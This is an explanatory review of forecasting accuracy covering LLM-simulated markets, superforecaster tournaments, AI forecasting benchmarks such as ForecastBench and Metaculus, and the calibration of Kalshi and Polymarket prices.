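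Mixing models made the result unpredictable. With the same mix of six models in every market, a bubble formed in about half of 50 runs. The rational models also behaved differently around others. Alongside five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini 3 Flash stopped predicting 60 and followed the trend, which made it money and made the bubbles sharper. A forecast of a crash therefore depends heavily on which traders the researcher puts in the market. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites Lopez-Lira (2025) as showing that model traders can consistently follow a strategy, such as buying undervalued shares or chasing rising prices, and that their markets have realistic features. Researchers still have to find out how many real traders follow each strategy.

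Maresca's own experiment shows that results from simulated traders can be hard to interpret. A prediction-market contract that pays out in two years ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere, which discourages trading and pushes prices toward 50%. Extending the wait from four days to two years biased simulated prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in a study of real trades. Earlier research may have overstated the problem, as Maresca suggests, or the simulated traders may have been more rational than real ones.

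### When traders act on a forecast

A published forecast can change the price it predicts, which economists call reflexivity. Yong Suk Lee (2026), in *Position*, names this kind of feedback as a central difficulty in economic prediction, alongside the Lucas critique. The market used by Saxena and colleagues makes it easy to calculate. The current price is

$$p = \frac{\text{average prediction of the next price} + 3}{1.05}$$

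where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 63/1.05, which is 60.

Now suppose a company runs a flawed simulation and announces every period that the next price will be 80. Some traders adopt its forecast, and the others keep predicting 60.

| Traders who adopt the forecast | Average prediction | Price | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
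| None | 60 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Half | 70 | 69.5 | 10.5 |
| All | 80 | 79.0 | 1.0 |

The asset is worth 60 in every row. If $a$ is the share of traders who follow a forecast $F$, the forecast's error is

$$F - p = \frac{(F - 60)(1.05 - a)}{1.05}$$

so the error shrinks as the company gains followers, even though the simulation is no better. At full adoption, the forecast looks about 21 times as accurate as it would with no followers. If the followers lose faith and return to predicting 60, the price falls by 19 at once.

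Feedback can also ruin a good forecast. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that a share trading at $100 will reach $110 next month. If enough traders believe it, they buy today until the price is close to $110, leaving almost none of the predicted 10% gain for later buyers. A backtest can't detect either effect, because it uses prices from before any trader had seen the forecast.

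## Forecasting tournaments between experts, crowds, markets and language models

In a forecasting tournament, entrants state their probabilities before the events happen, which rules out the usual problems of a backtest. They also answer the same questions, so their scores are directly comparable. Tournaments have shown which people forecast well and how best to combine their forecasts. More recently, they have shown how well language models forecast when simply asked for a probability, which is the baseline a simulated population has to beat.

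### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with how accurately people forecast. Finding out who forecasts well therefore requires collecting and scoring a large number of forecasts.

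The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for such a test from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups forecast about 500 events, such as whether a world leader would stay in power or which countries would be free of Ebola by a certain date, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania.

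The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree through professional societies, research institutes and alumni associations. Before they started, they took about two hours of psychological and political tests and an hour of online training. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained control group.

At the end of each season, the project invited the top 2% of each experimental group to become superforecasters. It ranked participants by Brier score if they stated probabilities and by earnings if they traded in a market. Most superforecasters then worked in small teams, where they shared information but gave their own forecasts.

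Some of the people in the top 2% must have been lucky. The correlation between ranks in one season and the next was 0.38 among ordinary forecasters who stated probabilities and only 0.20 among market traders, perhaps because a single large bet can decide a trader's earnings. But the superforecasters kept doing well as a group. Penn Today reports that their combined forecasts were about 30% better than those of the intelligence community, even though its analysts could read classified information.

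Superforecasters who had already spent a season on the elite teams scored better the next year than newly promoted ones. They may have learned from their teams, or they may have been the most skilled, since they had proved themselves for longer.

### Prediction polls against prediction markets

In theory, a prediction market should be hard to beat, because anyone who knows better than the current price can profit by trading. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes a Good Judgment Project experiment that tested this. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a market or a prediction poll, in which they forecast alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 events over two seasons.

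Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. The teams had up to 15 members, and Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* reports that they made the best predictions of any group in the experiment.

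In the ordinary teams of the final season, the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of a forecaster with median accuracy. If the first says 80% and the second says 50%, their weighted average is (16 × 80 + 50)/17, or about 78%, compared with a simple average of 65%.

The final adjustment, extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%. If the average is $p$, the extremized forecast is

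$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. With $a = 2$, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

A group should be more confident than its average member when its members have different evidence. Suppose two people start out thinking that an event is as likely as not, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70% (odds of 7 to 3). If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The formula does the same thing by raising the odds to the power $a$. But if both people had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be the right answer and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

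The right value of $a$ therefore depends partly on how much information the forecasters share. Based on earlier seasons, the project used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters. These values turn a forecast of 0.70 into 0.78 and 0.75, respectively. A thousand personas that run on one language model share most of their information, so their agreement is a weak reason to extremize. Extremizing might still help if the model tends to hedge, but a researcher would need a record of the model's past forecasts to know whether it does.

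In the tournament's third season, the project also compared a market with the stated beliefs of its own traders. It asked 535 traders to give a probability before each order they placed on 113 yes-or-no questions. The comparison was fairer because the same people produced both forecasts and saw the same prices. The scores below use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, and each step in the table is added to the earlier ones.

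| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of traders' stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Giving more weight to accurate traders | 0.217 |
| Extremizing the result | 0.210 |

The traders' beliefs were clearly less accurate than the price before the adjustments and slightly more accurate after all of them, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The average of the price and the adjusted beliefs was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the traders must have known something that their trades had not fully reflected in the price.

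The market in these comparisons was a continuous double auction, in which traders buy from and sell to one another. If few people are interested in a question, the last price may be old or hard to trade at. One alternative is an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. For a contract that pays $100, it sets the price of a "yes" share at

$$100 \times \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b} + e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}$$

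Here $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers of shares traded on each outcome, and a larger $b$ means each trade moves the price less. The project set $b$ to 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market would raise the price from $50 to $59.87.

The project randomly assigned more than 1,300 traders to one of the two designs, with the same 147 questions in each. The market maker scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245, and the gap was larger on questions that attracted few traders. Some of the polls' earlier lead may therefore have come from the type of market they were compared with.

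### Choosing the forecasters

In the tournament's last season, which had 136 questions, Atanasov and colleagues compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters in both systems. The markets used the market maker.

| Brier score (number of people) | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404) | 0.173 (122) |
| Team prediction poll | 0.203 (430) | 0.156 (139) |

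The choice of forecasters mattered about three times as much as the choice between polls and markets. Using superforecasters improved the score by an average of 0.045, while using a poll instead of a market improved it by 0.015, a difference that could be due to chance. The project did not assign superforecasters to polls and markets at random, and most of those who had a choice preferred the polls. This makes the small difference between the elite poll and the elite market harder to interpret.

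A small group of superforecasters provided most of the benefit. Atanasov and colleagues drew ten samples, each made up of two superforecaster teams (24 to 28 people), and took a simple average of each sample's forecasts. All ten averages were more accurate than the weighted and extremized forecasts of the 430 ordinary poll members. A larger crowd can't make up for a lack of skill if the extra people bring little new information.

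The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the polls, superforecasters had a resolution of 0.44 and ordinary forecasters 0.37. Their calibration was almost identical, so recalibrating the ordinary crowd's forecasts could not have closed the gap.

The superforecasters' market was less well calibrated because its prices were too close to 50%. Extremizing them with $a = 1.32$, a value that also suited the previous season's market, improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161, most of the way to the poll's 0.156. Much of the poll's remaining lead therefore came from an adjustment that anyone could make to a market price.

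Good Judgment, which now sells superforecasters' predictions, has also compared them with Polymarket, a real-money market. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares their forecasts of 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. On days when both made a forecast, the superforecasters had an average score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. When each meeting was weighted equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, but the comparison includes every meeting for which both had forecasts. Its main limitation is the small number of decisions. The 1,756 daily forecasts cover only 25, all on interest rates, and central banks often react to the same economic news.

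### Subject knowledge and forecasting skill

The most direct alternative to simulating public opinion is to ask the people who study it for forecasts. In two tournaments, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) gave teams of social scientists past data on subjects such as political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States, and asked them for monthly forecasts up to a year ahead. Eighty-six teams entered the first tournament and 120 the second.

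On average, the social scientists did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public or simple statistical rules, such as predicting the historical average. But teams with expertise in the topic were more accurate than other teams, as were those that used simpler models and relied on past data.

Together with Tetlock's finding, this suggests that expertise helps most when it is specific and the expert starts from past data. It also makes experts a weak benchmark for some simulations, because a simulated population that beats a panel of professors on a slow-moving trend may still be less accurate than a forecast of no change.

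### ForecastBench

Direct model forecasts have improved a great deal since 2024, which has raised the baseline for simulations. The best-known test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. It takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and creates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that in ForecastBench's first results, from 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121 on the shorter Brier scale. The best language models were only about as accurate as the public, scoring about 0.122, even when they saw the human crowd's forecasts for the market questions. Without those forecasts they did worse, scoring about 0.136.

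Superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems in the spring of 2026. Their Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had caught up by July. A system from Cassi AI was at the top, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

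Cassi's program breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. The models forecast the outcome directly, without simulating people such as voters or shoppers.

Superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and the newest systems have answered different questions. Epoch AI says the leaderboard adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to a scale on which 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. The adjustment makes a comparison possible, but the Forecasting Research Institute says it becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

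On market questions, ForecastBench also gives entrants the market's current price, which they can copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how each entrant would have done by copying it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the market price. None did reliably better after correction for multiple comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

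Without that correction, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly identify about 26 of 527 forecasters as better than the market, even if all of them were only as good as the market. Dominus's result also shows how hard it would be for a simulated population to beat the market on any question that already has one.

### People against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments between its professional forecasters and AI bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. The table shows the average score per question for a team of leading bots competing against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals won, and zero would be a tie.

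| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was far too small to be statistically significant. But when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

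In the summer results, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The Good Judgment Project had likewise found that a small group of good human forecasters beats a much larger ordinary one.

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a public competition in which people and bots compete directly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

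Some earlier announcements that AI had reached this level were premature. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a test on 177 past questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had recalibrated the model's probabilities but not the crowd's. Without that step, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The result also did not hold up on a different set of questions. Tests of simulated populations need the same check, because recalibrating only the simulation, and not the market price or direct forecast it is compared with, could produce a lead in the same way.

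### How much depends on research

Most of these systems can search for news, which seems to account for much of their accuracy. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li and colleagues gave models only the wording of questions from Polymarket. On questions from after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Using the overall frequency of "yes" as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216, so the models were only modestly more accurate than this baseline.

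Li and colleagues took their questions from a prediction market but did not compare the models with the market's prices, so their study can't show whether the models would have beaten traders. It does add to the evidence that models make similar mistakes, since the models' squared errors on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.62.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents forecast when they can follow the news for months. It replayed January to March 2026 day by day for agents whose training had ended earlier. The agents could search a stored collection of news articles up to the replayed date and change their forecasts at any time. The name is a little misleading, because the agents forecast real events and do not play the people involved.

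The 330 questions had no list of answers to choose from, so the agents had to come up with the possible outcomes as well as their probabilities. Goel and colleagues scored each question as

$$1 - \sum_o (p_o - y_o)^2$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of outcome $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the correct outcome and 0 for the others. An agent that gives the correct answer 60% and a wrong one 20% scores 0.80. If it reverses those probabilities, it scores 0, the same as an agent that leaves the question blank.

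The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, ranked the correct answer first on 25% of the questions. Its accuracy fell to 18% when it received no new articles after the start, and rose to 31% when the researchers asked it each question separately on the day before the outcome. The agent had access to the same news in the long version of the test, but it did not always update its earlier forecasts. Several agents based on open models had negative scores when they used their standard software, so they would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

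Some of the questions also had markets on Polymarket. GPT-5.5 moved ahead of the market on the winners of the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential runoff, but did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election. Goel and colleagues note that the latter two results depend on adding up people's preferences. A simulated electorate ought to help with such questions, although two examples are too few to show that direct forecasts are generally weak on them.

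The researchers also let three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 forecast together. Each could see the group's current average, as traders can see a market price. The scoring rewarded useful forecasts that differed from the group's, yet the agents moved toward the average and became more alike over time. When they worked alone, their forecasts drifted apart. The group was no more accurate than a single agent.

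Three copies of one model with the same news have little new information to exchange. In a simulation whose agents all run on one model, sharing answers may likewise make those answers more alike without making them more accurate. But this experiment was small, and agents with different news sources might have done better.

### The trading trial in Texas

An agent that trades has to estimate a probability, as it would in a tournament, but it also has to decide how much to bet and act before the price moves. Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* describes a trial during the Texas primary elections in March 2026. Two political scientists traded on election night with a statistical model, while autonomous agents looked for trades in the same markets.

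The agents used a design that has matched superforecasters on standard tests. Several of them researched a question independently, and a supervisor settled their disagreements and adjusted the final probability. On election night they were too slow, and good prices were usually gone by the time they made a recommendation. Some of their reasoning was also weak. For instance, they suggested that a primary win for Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, would lead to a longer federal government shutdown.

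The political scientists had used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build a live display for their model in an hour or two. As counties reported, the model compared the results with past elections and estimated the votes still to come. It indicated a narrow first-round lead for Senator John Cornyn over Paxton. The researchers bought a contract on a Cornyn lead of less than three points for 20 cents, and it ended the night above 90 cents. Their trades returned 24% overall.

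Free Systems reports no profit or loss for the agents, so their performance can't be compared numerically with the people's. The people also had a model built for election nights, and luck could easily have affected the result because the trial covered only one night in one state. The author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, one of the exchanges. Still, the agents' slowness is a real limitation, and an ordinary tournament would not have revealed it because entrants have hours or days to answer.

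Kalshi gave Paxton an 82% chance of winning the nomination. He finished second in the first round, but the race went to a runoff, so the trial does not show that the market was badly wrong about him. The contracts on the size of the first-round lead are better evidence of mispricing, because they paid out on that round's result.

Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* reports more basic errors in an earlier agent from the same author. The agent gave the Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both houses of Congress in 2026 because it treated the election as if it had already taken place and they had won. Telling the agent the date fixed most errors of this kind. It also sometimes gave two rival candidates probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

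Other trading records are mixed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day trial in which six leading models traded with real money. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while their losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who claimed that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Nobody can tell how much of that gain was luck without knowing how many other bots lost their money.

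### Simulated populations and direct forecasts

No published results from these tournaments compare a simulated population with a direct forecast from the same language model. The leading systems with published methods work by researching a question and estimating the probability of an outcome. Some use several agents, which act as analysts and reviewers rather than members of the public.

The few comparisons made outside tournaments had mixed results. MiroFish did no better than the model it ran on, and the personas in Bang and colleagues' survey tests did not consistently do better than asking directly for percentages. ConsumerSim beat the model it ran on, but it was helped by rates fitted to earlier data.

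Metaculus has already run a similar experiment with search tools. In its spring 2026 tournament, eleven of its bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search methods. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that any differences in their scores could have been due to chance. The same design would work for simulated people, with one bot asking the model for a probability and a second giving the same model the same news but having it simulate a population before giving its probability.

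The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, which would be enough to detect an advantage of about 0.016 in Brier score under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculation. However, not all of these questions would suit a simulated population. It is clear whom to simulate when forecasting a vote or an approval rating, but much less clear when forecasting a court ruling or the number of measles cases.

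Conditional questions would also suit such a test. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it is still unknown how well they do on conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. People who sell simulations say they are most useful for conditional questions. A tournament could score these forecasts when the condition came true and cancel the rest, though that would test only the forecast of what happens if the condition is met.

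## The accuracy record of real-money prediction markets

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money exchanges, have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, compared with the few hundred questions in a forecasting tournament. That many contracts is enough to check how often events happen at each price. The results matter for simulated populations because a market price is often the best free forecast available, and some of its errors are regular enough to correct.

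### How a price gathers information

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could collect. Suppose three candidates are seeking a nomination, and half the traders have learned that A will withdraw while the other half have learned that B will. The first group sells A and the second sells B, so both prices fall. The first group sees B's price falling, guesses that others know something about B, and buys C. C's price can approach $1 although no trader began with enough information to predict the result.

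Laboratory markets in the 1980s showed that trading can pool partial information, according to Maresca's review of earlier research. Later experiments found that pooling works better when traders have experience, and that accurate prices often depend on a small group who correct other traders' mistakes. In the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, were closer to the result than a single poll in 74% of 964 comparisons. This kind of comparison favors the market, though, because traders can read all the polls.

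### When a price is not a probability

Trading costs allow small errors to persist. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged whoever accepted an offer a fee of $0.07P(1-P)$ dollars per contract, where $P$ is the price in dollars. At a price of 50 cents the fee was 1.75 cents, so a trader who thought the true chance was 51% had no reason to buy, because the expected gain before the fee was only 1 cent.

Thin trading leaves more room for error. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces Kalshi's offers on May 7, 2025, for a contract on whether American consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A trader could buy "yes" for 32 cents or "no" for 72 cents. Buying "no" at 72 is the same as selling "yes" at 28, so the offers were consistent with any probability from 28% to 32%.

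Traders also care about risk. An importer who would lose money from a new tariff might pay 35 cents for a contract with a 30% chance of paying $1, because it pays out when the importer needs the money. If many traders want the same insurance, the price will overstate the chance of the tariff.

Even without costs or insurance, a price need not equal the average trader's belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 by imagining traders with equal wealth who each stake all of it on the side they think is underpriced. If "yes" costs 70 cents and "no" costs 30, then 70% of the money must be on "yes". So 70% of traders think the chance is at least 70%, and the rest think it is at most 70%. The average belief could be as low as 49%, if the first group all believe 70% and the second all believe 0%, or as high as 91%, if the first group are all certain of "yes" and the second all believe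 70%. For a price of $p$, the range is $p^2$ to $2p-p^2$. Under other assumptions about how people size their bets, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

Prices can also differ from probabilities because bets tie up money. A contract with a 95% chance of paying $1 in a year has an expected payment of 95 cents. If money can earn 5% elsewhere, that payment is worth 0.95/1.05 today, or about 90 cents. The same calculation for a "no" contract gives the lowest "yes" price at which betting against the event breaks even.

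| True chance of paying $1 in a year | Highest price worth paying for "yes" | Lowest "yes" price at which "no" is worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5 cents | 95.2 cents |
| 50% | 47.6 cents | 52.4 cents |
| 5% | 4.8 cents | 9.5 cents |

When the market price is between the two prices, even a trader who knows the true probability cannot gain by trading, so an error can stay uncorrected. That range lies almost entirely below the true probability for likely events and almost entirely above it for unlikely ones, which pulls prices toward 50%. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, which should narrow the range. In Maresca's simulated markets, where the traders were language models, interest restored about 83% of the accuracy lost by extending the wait to two years.

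Contracts on unlikely outcomes also tend to be overpriced for reasons unrelated to interest. Gamblers have overpaid for long shots at racetracks for decades, a pattern economists call the favorite-longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the bias on Kalshi with a model in which the average trader's estimate lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so the average trader estimates a 5% chance at about 9%.

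### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

Bürgi and colleagues tracked 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, recording daily prices for up to ten days before each market closed. Events with higher prices happened more often, and the average error shrank as closing approached. But people who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

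These losses make the forecasts look worse than they were. According to the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data, contracts at 5 cents paid out about 3.4% of the time and contracts at 95 cents about 96.5% of the time. A buyer at 5 cents loses almost a third of the stake on average. Someone who reads the same price as a probability is off by 1.6 percentage points, which adds about 0.0003 to the expected Brier score.

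*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found much larger errors in politics, using 353 million trades on both exchanges up to the end of 2025. Le estimated how far prices would have to move to match the outcomes, using the Good Judgment Project's extremizing formula with an added constant for any general lean toward "yes" or "no". In this formula, an exponent above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and one below 1 means they were too extreme. The table gives the exponents for Kalshi.

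| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before closing | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If the constant is ignored, a political contract that costs 70 cents a few days before closing corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Weather prices were too extreme in the final hours, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest forecast. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that pooling all time horizons can hide such errors, because the errors for long shots far from the deadline and for favorites near it can be in opposite directions.

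Politics was the worst-calibrated subject on Kalshi, but it had the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.156 to 0.185 for the others. Political prices separated likely from unlikely events far better, with a resolution of 0.147 against at most 0.087 for other subjects. A simple adjustment can fix this kind of poor calibration, as with forecaster C in the earlier example of Senate races.

Bürgi and colleagues, by contrast, found a somewhat weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects. Le gives more weight to large trades, which on Kalshi were associated with political prices even closer to 50%, while Bürgi and colleagues count each contract once a day. Le also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95. Le's 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi are less evidence than they seem, because they concern only about 850 separate events, many of which depended on the 2024 election.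 On Polymarket, however, political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average exponent of 1.45.

The choice of weights can reverse a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated what traders would have earned by buying contracts for less than 10 cents and holding them until the market resolved.

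| Subject | Return if every market counts equally | Return if every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Cryptocurrency | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

Across all subjects, long shots lost 6% by the first method and 19% by the second. But they gained 4% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe combined markets on the same event, such as the contracts on each candidate in one election, before calculating returns. The 19% loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. It also corresponds to an error of only 0.23 percentage points in the probability, because the typical dollar was spent on contracts that cost little more than a cent.

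More trading does not reliably make prices more accurate. Bürgi and colleagues found the largest bias in the least-traded fifth of Kalshi contracts, but little difference among the rest. Dan Schwarz, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, analyzed both exchanges in the magazine Asterisk (2026). He found that markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, but found no statistically significant relationship among shorter ones.

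Tests that compare simulated electorates with prediction markets need to correct the market price for these patterns. If political events priced at 70% happen 83% of the time, a simulation could beat the raw price on those events by about 0.017 in Brier score just by copying the price and raising it to 83%.

### The 2024 election

Polymarket and Kalshi favored the winner of every state in the 2024 presidential election, which gave them a reputation for near-infallibility. State results tended to move together, however, so they were not independent tests of accuracy. The presidential contract traded near 62 cents on election night. A 62% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of 0.144, which is respectable but does not prove unusual foresight.

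In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges, with over $2 billion in trades during the last five weeks of the campaign. On election eve, 93% of the markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These percentages are a poor way to rank the exchanges, because the exchanges offered different questions and a losing favorite counts as one failure whether its price was 55% or 95%.

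Their stronger evidence is that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and the opportunities for riskless profit peaked in the final two weeks. If "yes" costs 55 cents on one exchange and "no" costs 41 cents on another, anyone who buys both pays 96 cents for a certain dollar, before fees. The two prices also imply chances of 55% and 59% for the same event, so at least one is wrong. Daily price changes also tended to reverse or showed little connection with one another, which suggests that traders were reacting partly to the market itself. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that the researchers suspect herd behavior.

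In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts from three statistical models with those from a market for the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. They argue against scoring forecasts by the average daily Brier score, because it can reward a model for a flaw. Suppose a model always raises a party's chance of winning from 50% to 70% after its convention, then lets it drift back. If that party wins, the jump improves the model's score on the days at 70% from 0.25 to 0.09, even though the jump was predictably temporary.

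They instead imagined a trader who believes the model and bets against the market. In the convention example, if the market stays at 50 cents, the trader buys at that price, sells at the same price when the model's forecast changes, and earns nothing. By this test, no model beat the market on the presidency, but some clearly beat it in less visible races. A simulated electorate may therefore have its best chance of beating the market in races that few traders follow, but those races also tend to have fewer polls for correcting the simulation.

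### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

Economic indicators allow a more regular comparison with professional forecasters. The Federal Reserve working paper *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) converts Kalshi's prices into full probability distributions. Kalshi sells a series of contracts, each on whether the interest rate will be above a different level. If "above 4%" costs 40 cents and "above 4.25%" costs 22 cents, the difference implies an 18% chance that the rate will be above 4% but no higher than 4.25%.

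They compared these forecasts with Bloomberg's consensus survey of economists and with futures on the federal funds rate, the interest rate the Federal Reserve uses to steer the economy. The data begin in 2022, and the forecasts come from the day of each announcement.

| Average absolute error, percentage points | Survey or futures | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
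| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's median was somewhat more accurate than the economists' forecasts on overall inflation. The differences for unemployment and for inflation without food and energy could be due to chance. Traders can read the economists' forecasts before trading, so Kalshi's advantage on overall inflation does not show that traders would do as well without them.

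Kalshi's perfect score on interest rates is partly a result of using the median forecast. The Federal Reserve moves its rate in quarter-point steps, and the median always falls on one of those steps. If traders see a 90% chance of no change and a 10% chance of a quarter-point cut, and the rate stays the same, the mean is off by 0.025 percentage points while the median is exactly right. Kalshi's mean was no more accurate than the futures, which also give a mean. Diercks and colleagues attribute Kalshi's advantage over futures to one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly favored a half-point cut over a quarter-point one.

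About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors on interest rates were similar to those of the professionals surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Kalshi has the practical advantage of updating continuously and showing how uncertain traders are. The probability distributions implied by its prices were fairly well calibrated, although low inflation and low unemployment happened slightly more often than prices implied. Traders who pay extra for protection against bad economic news could produce that error. The distributions would be a demanding benchmark for simulated economies. Researchers could publish a simulated distribution for each announcement and compare its score with Kalshi's month by month.

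### Upsets in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin

The markets' reputation suffered in 2026. In August, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley won. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that the polls had also favored Hong. In October, the markets gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of becoming president of Brazil, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article that also lists Serbia among the year's elections won by supposed long shots.

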